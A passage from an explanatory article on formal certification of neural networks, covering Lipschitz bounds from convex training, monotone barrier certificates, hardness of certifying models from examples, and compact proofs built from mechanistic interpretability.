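for every pair of inputs. If L is at most 5, moving an input by 0.1 moves the prediction by at most 0.5, anywhere in the input space. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but a semidefinite program gives an upper bound. For the two-ReLU network that computes |x|, this program gives exactly 1, while multiplying the sizes of the two layers gives 2.

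The method alternates between tightening the bound for the current weights and solving a convex problem for better hidden weights. The training objective, squared error plus the penalty, cannot rise. The experiments used networks with 100 hidden units on small regression datasets. When applied to networks that an earlier method had trained with the same penalty, the convex step lowered the objective by an average of 3.7% to 7.5%, depending on the dataset. When Yin and Lesage-Landry instead sampled half of the starting network's activation patterns, the objective ended higher than it started on every dataset, and on two of them it more than doubled on average.

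They judged robustness by attacking the networks on test data, and in eight combinations of dataset and starting method, theirs alone had the lowest median error at every attack strength. The Lipschitz bound is stronger evidence, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. One can compute this bound for any trained network of this kind, whether or not the training was convex, but convex training makes the bound smaller for a given error.

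### Properties that hold for any weights

Designers can avoid much of the work of certifying a network by choosing an architecture in which the property always holds. In a monotone network, for example, the output never falls when an input rises. If each input varies within a fixed range, the output is lowest when every input is at its minimum and highest when every input is at its maximum. Running the network at those two points gives the exact output range, regardless of the number of inputs or the training algorithm.

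A monotone network cannot compute |x|. Writing |x| as the difference of two monotone functions, as in Zimmermann and Loho's split, makes the bounds inexact. For x between −1 and 1, bounding each term of |x| = 2·max{x, 0} − x by its values at the endpoints gives a range of [−1, 3], which is wider than the interval method's.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses monotone networks as barrier certificates for systems that change over time, such as traffic or power grids. A barrier certificate is a function B that is below a chosen level on all starting states and above it on all unsafe states. No step of the system can take B from below that level to above it, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

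Suppose the length of a queue changes by the rule

next x = 0.5x + u,

where the number of arrivals u is between 0 and 1. The queue starts at 1 or less, and 3 or more is unsafe. Take B(x) = x and the level 2. A longer queue or more arrivals can only make the next queue longer, so the worst case is x = 2 and u = 1, which leads to 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. Checking this one point proves that the queue never exceeds 2.

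Alavi and colleagues prove that if a system is monotone and every state above an unsafe one is also unsafe, the system is safe exactly when a monotone barrier certificate exists. Their algorithm trains a monotone network to be that certificate and checks it at finitely many boundary points, using only a simulator of the system. If the algorithm succeeds, the proof holds for the whole continuous range of states. Under conditions on how the algorithm divides up the states, the number of simulator runs grows linearly with the number of state variables. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, where competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. These figures count system variables rather than neural network weights, but they are far larger than the few hundred hidden units in the convex experiments, and the gain comes from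 monotonicity.

A property of this kind can also survive ordinary training. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study a layer that divides a fixed resource among competing users. Its output is the solution of the equation

M = f + x₁·f/(K₁ + f) + … + xₙ·f/(Kₙ + f),

where M is the total amount of the resource, f is the amount left free, xⱼ is the abundance of user j, and a small Kⱼ means that the user binds the resource tightly. With M = 2 and one user with x = 2 and K = 1, the free amount is 1 and half of that user's sites are occupied. Adding an identical competitor reduces the occupied share to about 36%.

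Khodagholi and colleagues prove that adding a competitor to this layer always lowers the others' share of the resource, for all positive values of x and K. End-to-end training can therefore change the size of this effect but not its direction. When several pools of the resource interact, however, some of the guaranteed directions can be lost. The layer matched an ordinary network of the same size in predicting how strongly small RNA molecules suppress genes.

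### What testing alone cannot certify

Another way to certify a network might be to test it on enough examples, without examining its weights. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples it takes to show that a model computes the intended function exactly. The examples have to rule out every other function that a model of that size could compute.

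The proof constructs many circuits that are each wrong on only one input. Suppose a circuit of threshold units, like those of Blum and Rivest, computes the right function of n binary inputs. One additional unit can detect a single input pattern and make the circuit's answer wrong there, leaving all other answers unchanged. There are 2ⁿ such altered circuits, and each test example rules out only one of them. Anyone who knows only that the model might have one unit more than necessary must therefore test every possible input to be sure it is correct, which for 40 binary inputs means about a trillion tests. Without the extra unit, a modest number of examples would be enough for some functions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar result for a type of transformer with one extra attention head and six extra numbers in its residual stream.

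If the number of mistakes allowed grows only polynomially with the number of input bits, certification still requires exponentially many tests. Allowing a fixed share of mistakes requires fewer tests, but for a 40-bit function, a 1% share allows 11 billion mistakes.

Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with supervision of the intermediate steps. Some models made no errors in extensive training and validation checks but then made mistakes on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one another.

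A training certificate would not have helped, because every impostor that passes the tests has zero error on them and is therefore a global optimum of the training error on those examples. But the theorem assumes that the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who inspects the weights can notice the extra unit and work out when it fires.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact proofs*, a method from mechanistic interpretability, use that kind of inspection. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, researchers first explain how a trained model works. They then write a verifier, a program that takes the weights and the explanation and computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound has to hold in the worst case, so a poor explanation makes it weak but not false. A good explanation should make the bound tight and the computation short.

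*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers that output the largest number in a list. Suppose the list has four numbers, each between 0 and 63. A proof that requires no understanding of how the model works runs it on all 64⁴ lists, almost 17 million. If researchers find that the model's attention concentrates on the largest number and that the rest of the model copies it to the output, the verifier can instead compare the 4,096 pairs of numbers and bound how much attention the smaller ones could draw away in the worst case.

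In the experiments, proofs based on more understanding of the model needed less computation. The tightness of the limit also indicated how faithful an explanation was to the model. This is preliminary evidence, from models with a single attention layer, that understanding a network makes it easier to certify. The researchers could do little to shorten the part of the proof that covers what the model writes to its output after attention selects a number.

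In the argument about convex layers, the result connects premises 3 and 4. If convex training produced functions that people could understand, shorter proofs might follow. A solver's proof of optimality does not help the verifier in the same way, because it does not describe how the weights turn an input into an answer.

The main obstacle, as with interval bounds, is that worst-case errors add up. Some of what a trained model computes looks like noise that no explanation covers, and the verifier has to assume that all of it pushes the answer in the wrong direction. If 100 unexplained terms are each at most 0.01 in size, the verifier must allow for a total error of 1, although terms with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. *Compact Proofs* identifies this accumulation of errors as a key difficulty and suggests replacing the worst-case assumption with estimates of typical behaviour,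 but a bound based on such estimates would no longer be a certificate.
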